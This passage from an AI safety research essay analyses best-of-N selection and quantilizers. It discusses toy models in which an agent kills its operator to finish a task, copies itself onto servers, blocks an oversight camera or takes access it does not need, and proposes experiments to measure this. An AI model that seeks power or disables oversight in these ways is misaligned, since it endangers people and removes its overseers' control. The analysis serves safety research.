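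itaibn0 considered the equivalence a mark against quantilizers, because people at MIRI had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its output and were generally dissatisfied with the idea. A few bits might be enough to describe a short program that does something dangerous, such as walking to a computer and typing in a larger program.

This worry depends on the assumption in the first half of the argument that a strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. When asked about this, itaibn0 suggested that a random strategy might type out the right program early on and then ignore the remaining bits. That is a reasonable assumption about random programs, but it means that selection is only likely to find short ones. Best-of-1,000,000 provides about twenty bits of selection, which is less than three characters of ordinary computer text. If the drafts are random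 bytes, it is very unlikely to produce a working exploit or anything else useful. A quantilizer is only safe or capable relative to its base distribution, as noted in the reply about the coffee robot.

The number of bits of selection needed to get a plan from a language model depends on how rarely the model writes such a plan, not on the plan's length. The same is true of reward hacks. A 200-character script would need 1,600 bits if every byte were random. But if the model begins such a script once in a thousand drafts and then completes it without further prompting, ten bits are enough.

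The equivalence is also about how well the two systems achieve a goal, so it doesn't show that they are equally harmful. Two strategies with the same score can affect others differently.

Imitating a trustworthy person doesn't guarantee a small p either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards a model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. It uses algorithmic information theory to show that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor. A predictor with limited data has to leave some probability for things the trusted person would never do. The result concerns KL penalties, which are weaker than a cap on probability ratios, but the difference between the person and the predictor also matters for best-of-N.

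### A task that becomes easier with power

*The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) uses a toy model to show how a long task can make an extremely rare action likely. An agent has to place a brick on a tower at each of T steps while a human operator is present. At each step it places a steady brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly one with probability 1/4, kills the operator and places a steady brick with probability p = 10⁻²⁰, and otherwise does nothing, which fails the task. Kwa then considers only the plans that complete the tower, as if a quantilizer had selected for success.

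In the first version, wobbly bricks are fine. Killing the operator has no lasting benefit, and the probability that a successful plan avoids it is

1/(1+2p)ᵀ

This stays above one half until the tower has about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps.

In the second version, the clumsy operator knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. Once the agent kills him, it can use wobbly bricks again, so it has two kinds of brick to choose from at every later step instead of one. The odds that a successful plan includes the killing are about 4p·2ᵀ to one. They exceed one to one at 65 steps and 1,500 to one at 75. Making p smaller hardly helps, because each extra step doubles the odds. As a realistic counterpart, Kwa gives the example of an AI that copies itself onto 1,000 servers, which expands what it can do for as long as the copies run.

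The rise in probability from 10⁻²⁰ to near certainty does not refute the weak-selection argument, because it comes from conditioning on success, which is very strong selection. Only about one random plan in 10⁴² completes a 75-step tower, so finding one takes about 139 bits of selection. Best-of-16 on whole plans would return a plan that involves a killing with probability at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and it would essentially never build the tower.

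Selecting at each step works much better here. If the agent samples 32 actions per step and an evaluator picks a steady brick whenever there is one, the agent completes the 75-step tower about 99% of the time. Even if the evaluator preferred killing to everything else, the chance of killing over the whole task would be at most 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, because each selection can make an action with probability 10⁻²⁰ at most 32 times as likely. Accumulated selection is harmless here because the killing happens in a single, very rare step, but it would not be if the agent could gain power through many ordinary steps, like the slightly broader access requests.

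The killing also helps only because the rest of the plan is random. A builder that never places a wobbly brick gains nothing from the killing, so the model describes selection among clumsy plans better than it describes a skilled agent. Like other counting arguments, it is also weak if real agents don't choose each kind of plan in proportion to how many plans of that kind exist.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) partly supports the weak-selection explanation. It considers an agent that maximizes a fixed but imperfect score of outcomes, and defines catastrophe as performance well below what an agent with no information about its surroundings would achieve. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from competence. For example, a robot with random settings falls over, while a superintelligent robot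 with a random goal rearranges the world. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

A small N limits capability in this sense only if the capability comes from selection. It does in Kwa's game, where the random builder is incompetent without selection. But a strong language model may already be able to carry out a five-year plan without selection, and setting N to 1 wouldn't make it less competent. Marklund and colleagues distinguish between scoring outcomes and scoring the actions themselves, as in training a system to imitate people. That distinction is closer to the horizon explanation.

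### Evidence from trained models

Evidence from trained systems is much scarcer than arguments about decision rules or idealized agents, and little of that evidence involves best-of-N. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning and found signs that their theory may matter in practice, although the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons, which suggests that it understands the problem but doesn't show what it would do as an agent under selection.

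Weak systems can also look safe for reasons unrelated to weak selection or short horizons. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. No change of reward can redirect it to outcomes outside that room, so it shows no tendency to seek them. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms, such as Go-Explore, to be more retargetable because these can find more of the available outcomes. Similarly, a small model might show no power-seeking at N = 1,000 only because it can't write a workable plan for gaining power.

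The camera experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes closest to testing the horizon explanation, because blocking the camera disables oversight and the agent learned to block it only with a longer horizon. But the experiment used exact planning and reinforcement learning in a tiny grid, and it didn't vary N. None of these works sampled N complete runs from a capable agent and measured how often the selected run acquired access it didn't need.

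Researchers could run such a test without waiting for rare catastrophes. If an agent took unneeded access in 0.5% of its runs, best-of-16 could raise the rate to 7.7% at most. If the rate rose close to that limit when the evaluator scored final outcomes, but didn't rise when it scored only the steps themselves, that would be good evidence that the horizon matters even under weak selection.
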